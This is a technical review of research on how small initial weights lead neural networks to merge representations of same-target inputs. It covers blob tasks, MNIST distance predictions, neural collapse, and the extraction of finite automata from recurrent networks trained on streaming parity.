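Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the blob task in a network with a different design to test whether the result was universal. This network had four hidden layers of 100 tanh units each. They used 30 positions in each direction because the deeper network needed more data points to keep neighbouring blobs together. This made 900 images, each shown in both contexts, for 1,800 inputs of 27 numbers each.

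Within one context, all 30 blobs with the same relevant position have the same target, whatever their position in the other direction. The theory therefore predicts that they will merge when initial weights are small, collapsing the square of 900 blobs into a line of 30 points. With large initial weights, each context should keep its square. Van Rossem and Saxe found lines at a gain of 0.5 and squares at 2.0. Since tanh does not switch units off as ReLU does, the collapse doesn't seem to depend on that mechanism.

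But the formula predicts a single line, because blobs with the same target, such as 10, should merge even if they belong to different contexts. The two lines stayed apart at a gain of 0.5 but merged when Van Rossem and Saxe lowered the gain to 0.275.

Their explanation is that changing the context changes the input much more than moving a blob in the irrelevant direction does, so the distance between contexts takes longer to vanish. The theory's solution for equal targets suggests another possibility. With small initial weights, the representations of two inputs with the same target barely move toward each other. A larger input gap makes their initial distance larger, and much of that distance can remain.

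On this account, smaller initial weights make the lines merge by starting them closer together. Tanh is nearly linear for small signals, so lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.275 makes the initial squared distance between contexts after two layers about 11 times smaller. The targets still determine how long the lines become, and the gap is soon too small to notice compared with their length.

Training the network with a gain of 0.5 for longer could distinguish the two explanations. If the distance is only slow to vanish, the lines should eventually merge, but if it is left over from the start, most of it should remain. The existing runs cannot settle this because the run with a gain of 0.275 also had a higher learning rate and more epochs, which together amount to more than four times as much training.

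Both explanations also treat each pair separately, but the network needs the context to solve the task because most blobs have different targets in the two contexts. The context signal therefore has to affect the early layers before later layers can discard it.

This is why the networks of Flesch and colleagues, with their single hidden layer, could not have merged the two lines. A blob with equal horizontal and vertical positions has the same target in both contexts. To merge its two representations, any ReLU unit that is active for it must receive the same input from both context signals. Such a unit responds to every image in the same way in both contexts. The first context would require it to ignore vertical position and the second to ignore horizontal position, so it would carry no information about either. A unit that is inactive for all these equal-position blobs would have to be inactive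 for the other blobs too, because each of the others has the same target as one of the equal-position blobs.

Flesch and colleagues met a similar limit when they added a term to the loss to make the two strips parallel. They found no settings that worked with one hidden layer, but succeeded with two. They also trained a convolutional network on the tree pictures. When it started from small weights, its early layers had grids, its middle layers had strips at right angles, and its deep layers had parallel strips. When it started from large weights, every layer kept information about both features.

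### Training with Adam

The two-point equations poorly describe how representations change under Adam, but when van Rossem and Saxe trained with Adam, the final structures in both tasks were much the same as without it. With small initial weights, the 20-layer network again merged both XOR pairs, and the network with one hidden layer merged only one. In the blob task, the irrelevant direction again collapsed with small initial weights but not with large ones.

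The shallow XOR network was bound to fail again, because the proof holds however training finds the weights. The other results are more informative, and suggest that the tendency to merge inputs with the same target is more robust than the equations van Rossem and Saxe used to derive it. The convolutional network that Flesch and colleagues trained on tree pictures supports this, since they also used Adam.

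### When discarding detail helps

XOR has no unseen inputs, so we cannot use it to test whether a network that merges same-target pairs generalises better. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) used a version of XOR whose inputs were the sines and cosines of two angles. The target was 1 when exactly one of the two sines was positive. They left part of the range of angles out of training. Networks with small initial weights gave the right answers in the omitted range, but networks with large initial weights did not.

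The small-weight networks had learned to ignore the cosines. Angles of 30° and 150° have the same sine and opposite cosines, so a network that ignores cosines treats them as the same input, and learning the answer for one gives it the answer for the other. The large-weight networks kept random mixtures of all four inputs, so they could represent an unseen angle quite differently from anything in the training data.

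A similar benefit appeared in two macaques studied by Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. The animals saw a colour and then a shape, and an XOR rule determined whether they got a reward. Early in training, the researchers could decode the colour, the shape and the XOR of the two from the activity of prefrontal neurons. Over several weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, as did the shape's width, which never affected the reward, but the XOR signal remained. When new colours followed the same rule, the animals learned to anticipate the outcome sooner than they had with the first set.

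The macaques' neurons, however, began with a rich, apparently random mixture of features and lost some of them, whereas a small-weight network's representations start close together and separate only where the task requires it.

### What a later task may need

If two inputs have the same representation, no later layer can distinguish them. Suppose we keep the encoder of the deep XOR network and train a new decoder to output x₁. Each of the two merged points contains one input with x₁ = 0 and one with x₁ = 1, so the decoder can be right for only two of the four inputs. The network with one hidden layer doesn't match the theory, but its encoder still separates (1,0) from (0,1), so a new decoder can be right for three of the four.

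In the blob task, the network discards information in only one context at a time. If it discards vertical position in the first context, it can still output that position when we switch to the second. But neither context's representation is enough on its own for a new task that depends on both horizontal and vertical position, such as reporting their sum.

Small initial weights often leave two representations close together instead of exactly merged, so some of the detail may survive. A new decoder with large enough weights could use that small difference, but it would also amplify any noise in the hidden layer.

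*Features are fate* (2024) studied this trade-off in deep linear networks and shallow nonlinear ones. After rich training on a first task, a network could fail to transfer to tasks that needed other features. A lazy network avoided this, but was unlikely to do better than one trained from scratch, because it had learned no useful features. In the nonlinear networks, with a setting between rich and lazy training, the first task no longer made the second harder to learn.

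A network that learns tasks one after another can also forget the earlier ones. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that networks forgot more when their features changed more during training. But *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) found in simulations that feature learning can improve transfer when the tasks share useful structure, and does harm when the representation learned earlier is a poor fit for the later tasks.

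In image classifiers, the extreme case is neural collapse, in which all images of a class end up with almost the same representation in the late layers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that this severely reduces information needed for other tasks, such as outlining an object or filling in a missing part of an image. A label such as "dog" is the same whichever way the dog faces, so training on labels alone doesn't reward keeping that distinction.

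Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained the image classifier VGG17 on 100 classes and compared its layers. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting images unlike the training data (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning new classes (−0.60). Layers differ in other ways too, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of collapse. They therefore also controlled collapse directly, using a penalty that kept representations apart in the encoder and an added module that encouraged collapse just before the output. They then used the encoder to learn new classes and the layers after it to detect unfamiliar images.

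Another option is to make the detail relevant during training. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) compared recurrent networks that performed one task at a time, depending on context, with networks that performed several at once. Representations in the first kind collapsed to the minimum each task required, while those in the second kept information useful across tasks. In the two-point theory, adding a second output has a similar effect. If the blob network also had to report vertical position in the first context, blobs at different heights would have different targets, and the formula would no longer predict that their representations merge.

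## Handwritten digits: what survives with many data points

In the blob task, the images that should merge are easy to identify because they differ only in position and context. Handwritten digits vary in many ways at once, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. Van Rossem and Saxe used MNIST to see how much of their theory of two isolated points holds in a large dataset.

The network had four fully connected hidden layers, instead of 20, so that training from small weights would finish sooner. It used leaky ReLU and a small initial gain of 0.5. A figure caption gives the width as 100 units per layer, but the table of settings gives 200. The difference probably matters little to the results, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the width.

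### Two digits among 60,000

Van Rossem and Saxe randomly picked an image of a 0 and an image of a 1, trained the network on the full training set and tracked the pair. After they fitted the two effective learning rates, the theory's curves qualitatively resembled the measured ones. They chose these digits because they look distinct, and they note that the match is slightly worse for more similar digits. This experiment is a weaker test than the ones with two data points because they give no fit error for it and did not try the altered equations on it.

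The match between the curves is surprising, because the two images make up only a thirty-thousandth of the training set and their direct effect on each other is negligible. The thousands of other zeros and ones must be mostly responsible for separating them. If the zeros stay close together and the ones do too, each group moves roughly like a single point, and the fitted constants can account for its share of the data. The curves may therefore describe the two classes better than they describe the two individual images.

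### Local elasticity

Even then, the theory leaves out the other eight digits. Van Rossem and Saxe were encouraged to do this by local elasticity, which He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, introduced. A network is locally elastic if a gradient step on one example changes its output a lot for similar inputs and only a little for dissimilar ones. After a step on x, the relative effect on another input x′ is

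S(x, x′) = |change in f(x′)| / |change in f(x)|.

For small steps this is |K(x, x′)|/K(x, x), where K is the neural tangent kernel.

In a linear model, by contrast, a training step can change the output more at a distant input than at the input it trained on. If the model is f(x) = wx, a step that raises the output at x = 1 by 0.1 raises it at x = 10 by 1. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit passes on the effect only if it is active for both inputs, and distant inputs tend to share fewer active units. On two artificial datasets, He and Su found that the correlation between S and the distance between inputs was −0.97 and −0.92 in ReLU networks, but only −0.48 and −0.14 in linear networks of the same size.

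They also tested the idea on real images. In one test, they trained a network to separate fives and eights, which shared a label, from threes and nines. They then sorted the fives and eights into two groups according to how strongly a training step on one image affected the output for another. With one hidden layer, the groups matched the true digits with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4%, about chance, for a standard clustering method applied to the pixels. A small ResNet did no better than chance on this pair. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy never exceeded 63%. Local elasticity therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the data, which makes it a weak basis for a theory meant to hold regardless of architecture.

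Later work supports the basic observation. In an MNIST example from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), one training step on a 4 changed the predictions for a 9 more than those for a 0. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) shows that in a ResNet trained on MNIST, K becomes larger for pairs of images from the same class, so a step on one 0 changes the predictions for other 0s most. In *Imitating Deep Learning Dynamics via Locally Elastic Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021), Zhang, Wang and Su gave each training example its own equation of motion and concluded that local elasticity has a "decisive role" in training.

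The timing of local elasticity is a problem for the two-point theory, however. The theory describes how two representations first separate, so it requires the pair to be isolated early in training. He and Su found stronger local elasticity with trained weights than with random ones, and Su (2021) described it as a feature of the late stages of training. When the initial weights are small, all the representations start close together, so an early step on any image affects nearly all the others.

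### Distances among 100 digits

Van Rossem and Saxe next compared many distances at once with the theory's predictions. They trained the network 50 times from different random weights, measured the distances between the middle-layer representations of the first 100 images, and averaged them over the runs. After an adjustment described below, the correlation between the measured and predicted distances was 0.703, or 0.512 when pairs showing the same digit were excluded. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for about half of the variation across all pairs and about a quarter across pairs of different digits.

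The second figure is the harder test because same-digit pairs are easy to predict. They have equal targets, so the theory puts them close together, and any other theory that did the same would achieve much of the 0.703. The usual coding makes the target a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct digit and 0 elsewhere. Any two different digits then have the same target gap, √2, so the targets don't distinguish between the remaining pairs. For small initial weights, the two-point formula therefore makes their squared distance proportional to the distance between the images' pixels.

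So the 0.512 correlation mostly reflects whether images that differ more in their pixels end up further apart. That would be true to some extent of many smooth networks, perhaps even untrained ones. To show that the theory adds something, we would need to compare this correlation with the same one before training, or for networks with large initial weights, but van Rossem and Saxe report neither. They also average over 50 runs, which removes the differences between individual networks that matter to the question of why networks agree. They repeated the experiment with Adam and report that the predictions still held up well, but give no correlations for it.

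### Why pairwise predictions can contradict each other

The formula treats every pair separately, so its predictions may not fit together. Suppose A is an ordinary 4, B is a 4 that looks almost like a 9, and C is a 9. To keep the numbers simple, let the inputs be 0, 0.99 and 1, and let the targets be 0, 0 and 1. With small initial weights and equal effective learning rates, the predicted squared distance is the input gap times the target gap:

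- A and B: 0.99 × 0 = 0
- B and C: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- A and C: 1 × 1 = 1

A and B should therefore be at the same point, but C should be 0.1 from B and 1 from A. No arrangement of points can satisfy this, because the direct distance from A to C can't be longer than the distance through B (the triangle inequality).

To reduce such conflicts, van Rossem and Saxe adjusted each prediction using the neighbours of both points. If d_ij is the squared distance that the formula predicts for images i and j, the adjusted value is

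P_ij = Σ_k Σ_l e^(−d_ik) e^(−d_lj) d_kl.

The most weight goes to images k that should be near i and images l that should be near j. The large distance between A and C therefore raises the predictions for the other two pairs. The table applies this to the example, first with the predictions above and then with each multiplied by 100.

| Pair | Formula | After weighting | After weighting, with predictions 100 times larger |
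|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same target) | 0 | 1.37 | 37 |
| B and C | 0.01 | 1.38 | 101 |
| A and C | 1 | 1.15 | 101 |
| B and itself | 0 | 2.00 | 74 |

The triangle inequality now holds for the three pairs, but the distance from B to itself is no longer zero. In the middle column, the two 4s are further apart than A and C, which have different targets, so the theory's main prediction is absent there, though it returns in the last column. The overall scale of the predictions normally has no effect on a correlation, but here it changes which pairs are close. That scale depends on τ_y/τ_h, and the paper does not give the values used for this test.

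The formula adds up the weighted distances without dividing by the total weight. If the predicted distances between different digits are large, almost all the weight goes to images of the same digit as i or j, so the prediction for a 4 and a 9 becomes roughly the sum of the predictions for every 4 paired with every 9. All such pairs get nearly the same value, whatever the individual images look like, and the value is larger for digits that occur more often among the 100. In that case, the 0.512 is some evidence about which digits are far apart but little evidence about individual images.

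Van Rossem and Saxe call the method "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantees. A cleaner approach would be to search for an arrangement of 100 points whose distances are as close as possible to the predictions, since distances between points always obey the triangle inequality.

The linear approximation also introduces error. To check it, van Rossem and Saxe took 1,000 random pairs of MNIST images after 30 epochs of training and sorted them into ten groups by the distance between their representations. For both the encoder and the decoder, they compared the linear term with the next term, which measures curvature. The linear term dominated for nearby pairs but less so for distant ones. Training moves the representations of different digits apart, so the approximation is probably least reliable for the pairs behind the 0.512. Van Rossem and Saxe see "no clear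 path" to extending the theory to larger datasets.

### Neural collapse also predicts the blocks

Neural collapse, which can make representations less useful for later tasks, also makes images of the same digit cluster. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets, including MNIST, and kept training long after the networks had fitted almost every training label. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class moved closer to their mean, and the class means became equally distant from their common centre and from one another. With ten digits, the directions from the centre to any two means end up about 96 degrees apart (a cosine of −1/9).

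Neural collapse and the two-point theory therefore both predict the same-digit blocks, but their predictions differ for the other pairs. Under complete neural collapse, all pairs of different digits are equally far apart, so it cannot explain the variation behind the 0.512, while the two-point theory can explain at least part of it. But incomplete collapse, which is plausible in a middle layer, might leave a similar pattern, because some of the original differences between images would remain. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports preliminary evidence that some form of collapse also occurs before the last layer.

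*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) gives the usual explanation of neural collapse, which does not involve small initial weights. Like van Rossem and Saxe, it starts from the idea that a large network can approximate almost any function, so it treats the last hidden layer's activations as free variables. It then adds a penalty on the size of these activations and the output weights. If the classes are equally large and the layer has more units than there are classes, every local minimum of the loss is fully collapsed. In experiments with a ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, three quite different optimisers all produced collapse.

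This proof requires the penalty, and van Rossem and Saxe mention none in their experiments, so it may not explain their blocks. But it shows that such blocks can have another cause. Van Rossem and Saxe could have tested whether small initial weights are responsible by varying the initial scale, as they did for XOR and the blobs, but on MNIST they report only a gain of 0.5.

### No test on new digits

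Clusters in the training data can also form when a network has only memorised. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and sufficiently wide networks still collapsed, forming clusters of images that shared only a random label. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that neural collapse cannot indicate whether a network generalises. The blocks that the two-point formula predicts cannot indicate this either, because the formula uses only the inputs and targets. It would still predict a cluster for each label if the MNIST labels were random.

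Collapse and good performance often occur together. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) notes, however, that this lacked a rigorous explanation. The three optimisers that all produced collapse also reached notably different test accuracies. Hui and colleagues found that a ResNet's representations of CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. They also point out that a network could collapse perfectly on its training set and give random answers everywhere else.

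The positions of individual images may be more informative than the clusters. *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (2026) reports that when some training labels were wrong, the mislabelled images stayed scattered even as the class means approached equal spacing. Similar measurements on MNIST could help distinguish learning a digit's general shape from memorising particular examples.

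In their 2024 paper, Van Rossem and Saxe measured distances between training images and reported no accuracy on held-out data. Their MNIST result is therefore evidence about geometry and does not test their suggestion that small initial weights favour structured learning over overfitting. The nearest evidence comes from Woodworth and colleagues, who found that large initial weights led to more test errors on MNIST but did not compare hidden distances. Measuring hidden distances and test errors in the same networks, at several initial weight scales, would show whether the networks that best match the two-point theory also make the fewest errors on new digits. In their 2025 paper, Van Rossem and Saxe did test networks on unseen inputs, but they used recurrent networks and a much simpler task.

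## Streaming parity: from a memorised tree to a finite algorithm

In their 2025 paper on recurrent networks, van Rossem and Saxe used a task that makes it easy to tell whether a network has learned a rule or memorised examples. The input is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the target is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. They call this the streaming parity task because the network reads one symbol at a time and the sequence can be any length.

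Changing any single symbol changes the answer, so a network cannot get a new sequence right by copying the target of the most similar training sequence. Testing on sequences longer than those in training can therefore show whether a network has memorised the training sequences or learned to track whether the number of ones is odd or even. A network that memorised should be right about half the time on longer sequences, while one that tracks parity should be right at any length. Both can have the same training loss, because it depends only on the short sequences.

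Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten symbols. They used stochastic gradient descent on the squared error, without momentum or a penalty on large weights, and a small initial gain of 0.1. The loss went to zero on both the training sequences and sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

### Reading an automaton off the hidden layer

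A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step:

h_t = f_h(h_{t−1}, x_t) and y_t = f_y(h_t).

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, h_t is the hidden vector after that symbol and y_t is the output. The recurrent map f_h updates the hidden vector, and the output map f_y computes the output from it. The hidden vector is the network's only record of the earlier symbols. If two sequences lead to exactly the same hidden vector, the network will produce the same outputs for both from then on, as long as the same symbols follow.

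This suggests describing the network as a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states, including a starting state. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and each state has an output. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it.

To extract an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe ran every training sequence through the network and took each final hidden vector as a state. They treated two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the representations. Adding a symbol to a sequence shows which state comes next, and f_y gives each state's output.

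The choice of cutoff affects which automaton is extracted. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) used a similar method on networks trained to recognise simple languages, but compared hidden vectors by angle instead of distance. For the language made up of repetitions of "ab", a loose cutoff merged different states and produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With a very strict cutoff, the automaton was correct but had many more states than it needed.

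With a fixed cutoff, the number of states could also fall because the whole representation shrinks. Van Rossem and Saxe ruled this out by showing that the average distance between representations never fell during training.

### Memorising first, merging later

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton at every epoch. At the start of training, the automaton had few states and random outputs. Small weights should produce this, because they shrink the effect of each symbol at every later step, so the hidden vector depends on little more than the last symbol or two.

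During training, the states split until they formed a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. A complete tree for sequences of up to ten symbols has one state for the empty sequence, two for length 1, four for length 2 and so on up to 1,024 for length 10, or 2,047 in all. This is literal memorisation, and the tree has no branches for an eleventh symbol.

The states began to merge at about the time the training loss reached zero. Eventually the automaton became finite, with every symbol leading from each state to an existing state. The error on longer sequences then dropped suddenly, at the same time for every length.

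The network outputs the correct parity for sequences of any length if it fits the training set, which contains all sequences of up to ten symbols, and if every ten-symbol sequence has the same state as some shorter sequence. Two such sequences must have the same parity, because training sequences with different targets cannot share a state. Adding the same symbol to both keeps their states and parities equal. The longer sequence then has eleven symbols, while the shorter has at most ten, so the network was trained on the shorter one and gives the right output for both. The same argument extends to twelve symbols, thirteen and so on.

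Van Rossem and Saxe give a weaker condition, under which a finite learned automaton is guaranteed to match the task if the training set contains all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. For parity that length is 2, which is not enough. For example, an automaton that counts ones up to three and then stops counting, with outputs 0, 1, 0 and 0 for counts of zero to three, is right for every sequence of up to two symbols but wrong for 111. The training sequences have to reach all the states of the learned automaton, not just those of the task's automaton.

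All 103,460 pairs of representations that merged agreed on every possible future output. This is weak evidence for the theory. Sequences with different parity have different targets, so a network that fits the training set cannot merge them, whatever causes the mergers. About 1.05 million pairs of training sequences have the same parity and so could have merged. If the count comes from a single network trained on all of them, only about a tenth did.

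Merrill and Tsilivis had already seen something similar in tanh networks, which recognised each language perfectly within one or two epochs. With further training, the automata extracted from these networks tended to keep losing states for six of the seven languages. They called this implicit merging and suggested that gradient descent might be a process of merging states.

One of their tentative explanations was that training enlarges the weights, which pushes tanh units towards −1 or 1, where slightly different hidden vectors become the same. This cannot fully explain the mergers in van Rossem and Saxe's network, because its ReLU units have no upper limit.

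### The condition for a merger

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by adapting the final-distance formula that van Rossem and Saxe derived in 2024. Because the symbols are discrete, two inputs can no longer be arbitrarily close together, so the new version drops the input gap Δx and treats the two hidden vectors as freely adjustable. It also replaces the single decoder with N output maps, one for each continuation in the training set. A continuation is a string of further symbols, possibly empty, that can follow either sequence. The formula for the final distance in terms of A_high and A_low stays the same, but now

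A_high = ‖dh(0)‖² − (Nτ_y/τ_h) ⟨‖dy_i(0)‖²/‖dh(0)‖²⟩

A_low = √(Nτ_y/τ_h) √⟨‖Δy_i‖²⟩.

Here dy_i is the gap between the two predictions after continuation i, Δy_i is the gap between the two targets, and the angle brackets denote an average over continuations. The factor N appears because averaging the loss over N continuations divides the gradient for each output map by N, whereas the two hidden vectors receive gradients from all N continuations.

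The two representations merge if the final distance is zero. This requires A_low = 0, meaning the two sequences have the same target after every continuation. The formula then reduces to the larger of A_high and zero, so A_high must be negative or zero.

The next step is to estimate how A_high depends on the initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which one application of the recurrent map shrinks squared distances at the start of training, let m be the length of the shorter sequence, and let n be the length of the shortest continuation. The network applies the recurrent map at least m times to reach the two hidden vectors, so ‖dh(0)‖² is roughly proportional to G^m. It then applies the map at least n more times before the output, so the squared gain from hidden vector to output is roughly proportional to G^n. A_high is therefore negative when

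C < N·G^(n−m),

where C absorbs the constants of proportionality and the ratio τ_h/τ_y. Its value is unknown and depends on the architecture.

In the parity experiment n is 0, because every sequence in the training set has its own target. The table shows G^(n−m) for a mild and a stronger shrinkage.

| Length of the shorter sequence, m | G = 0.9 | G = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 32 |
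| 10 | 2.9 | 1,024 |

Suppose C is 100. With G = 0.5, a pair with m = 10 merges even if it has only one continuation, while a pair with m = 5 needs at least four continuations to merge. With G = 0.9, the pair with m = 10 needs at least 35.

In the original theory, small weights alone did not ensure an exact merger, because they could shrink the encoder's and decoder's gains equally. In the recurrent network, computing the hidden vector of a ten-symbol sequence applies the recurrent map ten times, but computing the output from that vector may not apply it at all. Smaller weights therefore reduce the encoder's gain much more than the decoder's, and this imbalance produces a merger.

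Consistent with the condition, van Rossem and Saxe found no mergers among pairs with the same future outputs until m reached a threshold. They also checked the linear approximation on 100 random pairs. In the pairs that merged, the linear term was on average at least ten times as large as the next term.

But the condition is only a rough guide, partly because the initial distance depends less on how long the sequences are than on how recently they differed. Two ten-symbol sequences that end in different symbols start about as far apart as the sequences 0 and 1, because the effect of the last symbol has not had time to fade. The distance shrinks as G^m only when the sequences share a long ending. This may be one reason many pairs above the threshold did not merge. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that some pairs never came close enough during training to interact, which is compatible with this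 explanation.

The factor N probably exaggerates the benefit of more data too. In A_high, N multiplies an average over continuations, which gives a sum over them, but the scaling argument treats every continuation as if it were as short as the shortest. For example, two five-symbol sequences in the parity dataset have 63 continuations of up to five symbols. With G = 0.5, the 2^k continuations of length k each contribute 0.5^k, so each length contributes 1 and the sum is 6 instead of 63. With G = 0.1, the sum is only 1.25, so long continuations hardly matter. The N output maps also share weights in a real recurrent network, whereas the theory lets each map change independently.

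More data did help in the experiments, but possibly not for the reason in the formula. For example, longer training sequences also allow larger values of m.

### Why accuracy jumps from 0.5 to 1.0

Van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weight scale and the size of the training set, and tested each network on 30 sequences of 100 symbols. All the networks fitted their training data, but with too little data or too large initial weights, test accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing, and the extracted automaton was a tree with a state for every training sequence. Test accuracy jumped to 1.0 with more data or smaller initial weights.

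This is the most direct evidence that small initial weights can lead a network to a structured solution instead of an overfitted one. Networks on both sides of the boundary could fit the same sequences, and changing the initial weight scale was enough to move a network from one side to the other. The effect is far larger than the modest difference in test error that Woodworth and colleagues found on MNIST.

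The merger condition partly explains why the boundary is so sharp, since G^(−m) changes quickly with G when m is large. Reducing G from 0.9 to 0.8 raises G^(−10) from 2.9 to 9.3. The length of the test sequences also matters. Suppose that each step after the tenth has a 10% chance of leading to a state for which the network has learned no correct continuation, after which it guesses. The chance of avoiding this for 90 steps is less than one in 10,000, so accuracy is still about 0.5. At 1% per step, accuracy is about 0.70, and at 0.1% it is about 0.96. A gradual increase in the number of mergers can therefore look like a sudden change when the test sequences are long. Test sequences of 11 or 12 symbols would better show whether the mergers themselves appear suddenly.

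### Shared algorithms and redundant states

The network needs only enough mergers to make the automaton finite. Pairs of short sequences often stay separate because G^(−m) is small for them, so the final automaton has many more states than the two that parity requires.

Van Rossem and Saxe showed that these extra states do not change the computation. They applied Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for merging states that give the same outputs for every continuation of the input, and recovered the two-state parity automaton.

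For example, one network might track both the parity and the last symbol, which takes four states, while another tracks only the parity. Both would compute the parity correctly for sequences of any length. But 11 and 110 would have different representations in the first network and the same one in the second. A linear map could predict the second network's hidden vectors from the first's, but not the other way round. Two networks can therefore learn the same algorithm and still fail a test of representational similarity.

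Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that different animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm, which would make their brain activity harder to compare.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied such differences on a much larger scale. The researchers trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including remembering the latest signal on several channels and tracking a position in space. When they strengthened feature learning, independently trained networks became more alike in their dynamics (how their hidden vectors changed over time) but less alike in their weights. The similarity of the networks' representations, which was measured separately, did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics.

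In the same study, Huang and colleagues found that richer training, with stronger feature learning, generally made performance worse and more variable when they doubled the length of the trials or of a delay within them. In the parity experiments, by contrast, the small initial weights associated with rich training led to perfect answers on much longer sequences.

The difference may come from when training stopped. Huang and colleagues stopped three epochs after the training error reached a set threshold, whereas the parity network started merging states only when its training loss was close to zero. The tasks may matter too, since position in space is continuous and no finite automaton can track it exactly.

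### Moving apart before merging

The adapted equations are still symmetric in the two points, so two points with the same targets never move apart. The equations therefore cannot explain why the network builds a tree first. Van Rossem and Saxe instead used the version with a fixed centre, in which the two hidden vectors have separate effective learning rates, 1/τ_h1 and 1/τ_h2. This gives a system of nine equations, which they solved numerically.

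A simplified case shows what happens. Hold the output map fixed, and suppose that two representations start at 0 and must both reach 1 to give the right output. One closes its remaining gap at a rate of 2 and the other at a rate of 1. After time t they are at 1 − e^(−2t) and 1 − e^(−t), so the distance between them is

e^(−t) − e^(−2t).

This grows from zero to 0.25 at t = 0.69, then shrinks back towards zero as the slower one catches up. If the two rates are equal, the distance between representations with the same targets can only shrink. (At this point the paper's appendix has "increase", but the equation beside it gives a decrease.)

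The learning rates should differ when the sequences have different lengths. The network applies the same recurrent map n times to produce the hidden vector for a sequence of length n, so a change to a weight can affect that vector n times. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore expect the effective learning rate to be proportional to n. As expected, pairs with very different lengths were more likely to move apart before merging. Pairs that first moved apart could also account for the entire drop in the number of states after the tree had formed.

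Mergers between sequences of different lengths are also what make the automaton finite. If ten-symbol sequences merged only with one another, the tree would end in fewer branches but still stop at length 10.

The network memorised the training data before it learned the finite algorithm, which does not fit the idea that small weights favour structure because structure reduces the loss fastest. The representations of two sequences with the same target can keep merging when the training loss is almost zero, because their outputs still differ slightly and correcting the difference draws the representations together.

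### Other tasks and other recurrent networks

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments with randomly generated automata of one to seven states in place of parity. They also tried tanh units, and an output map with a sudden step, which violates the theory's assumption of continuity. The results were similar, though noisier with the step. They argue that the theory only requires the predictions for two nearby representations to move closer, on average, when the representations do. The results of a test on transformers were less clear.

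These comparisons are qualitative, and the gain of the initial weights varied from 0.1 for parity with ReLU to 0.025 for the random automata and 0.01 for tanh. As in the two-point experiments, the results show that each network behaves as expected at some setting.

Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge that their theory leaves out interactions among many points, the effects of a particular architecture, regularisation and noise. They also note that a finite automaton may not fully describe a network that handles more complex or continuous data.

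The learned algorithm may not work at every length. A merger in these experiments only means that a distance fell below the cutoff, so small differences could remain and add up over a long sequence. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies this problem. In many recent recurrent networks, each symbol changes the hidden vector by an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Suppose such a network represents "even" as 1 and "odd" as −1, and multiplies the hidden value by −1 whenever it reads a 1. If an error moves the value from 1 to 1.1, reading more 1s gives −1.1, 1.1 and so on, and the error never fades.

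Chung and colleagues proved a general version of this. An affine map that returns every state exactly to itself cannot shrink errors in the directions that separate the states, but a nonlinear map can, because its slope can differ near each state.

They then trained networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. Nonlinear tanh networks kept at least 90% accuracy at 1,000 symbols on all three main tasks, and a ReLU network did so on the hardest task, which involves tracking the order of three objects. Most of the affine networks failed at shorter lengths. These results are the best from several settings and random starts, so they show what each design can achieve but don't measure its reliability.

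This makes it plausible that van Rossem and Saxe's ReLU network corrects small errors as it goes. But Chung and colleagues point out that parity is a weak test of error correction, because a small error that only changes sign does not affect the answer. Several of their affine networks also reached 1,000 symbols on parity. Correct answers at 10,000 symbols are therefore strong evidence of a general rule but do not prove that the network would never fail.

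Architecture can also determine whether a network's learned algorithm keeps working on sequences longer than those in training. In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) trained networks that update the hidden vector by reflecting it in a direction that depends on the symbol, then adding a vector that also depends on the symbol. The reflections alone are enough to solve parity. With the added vector, networks trained on 32-symbol sequences fitted them perfectly but were typically at chance by the 512th symbol, whereas all five networks without it were still perfect at that point.

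The networks that failed had learned the right reflections. When Howe set the added vector to zero after training, all five generalised without retraining. In another test, Howe started networks at an exact solution, with the added vector at zero. Training with Adam made this vector grow, and accuracy at the 512th symbol fell to chance.

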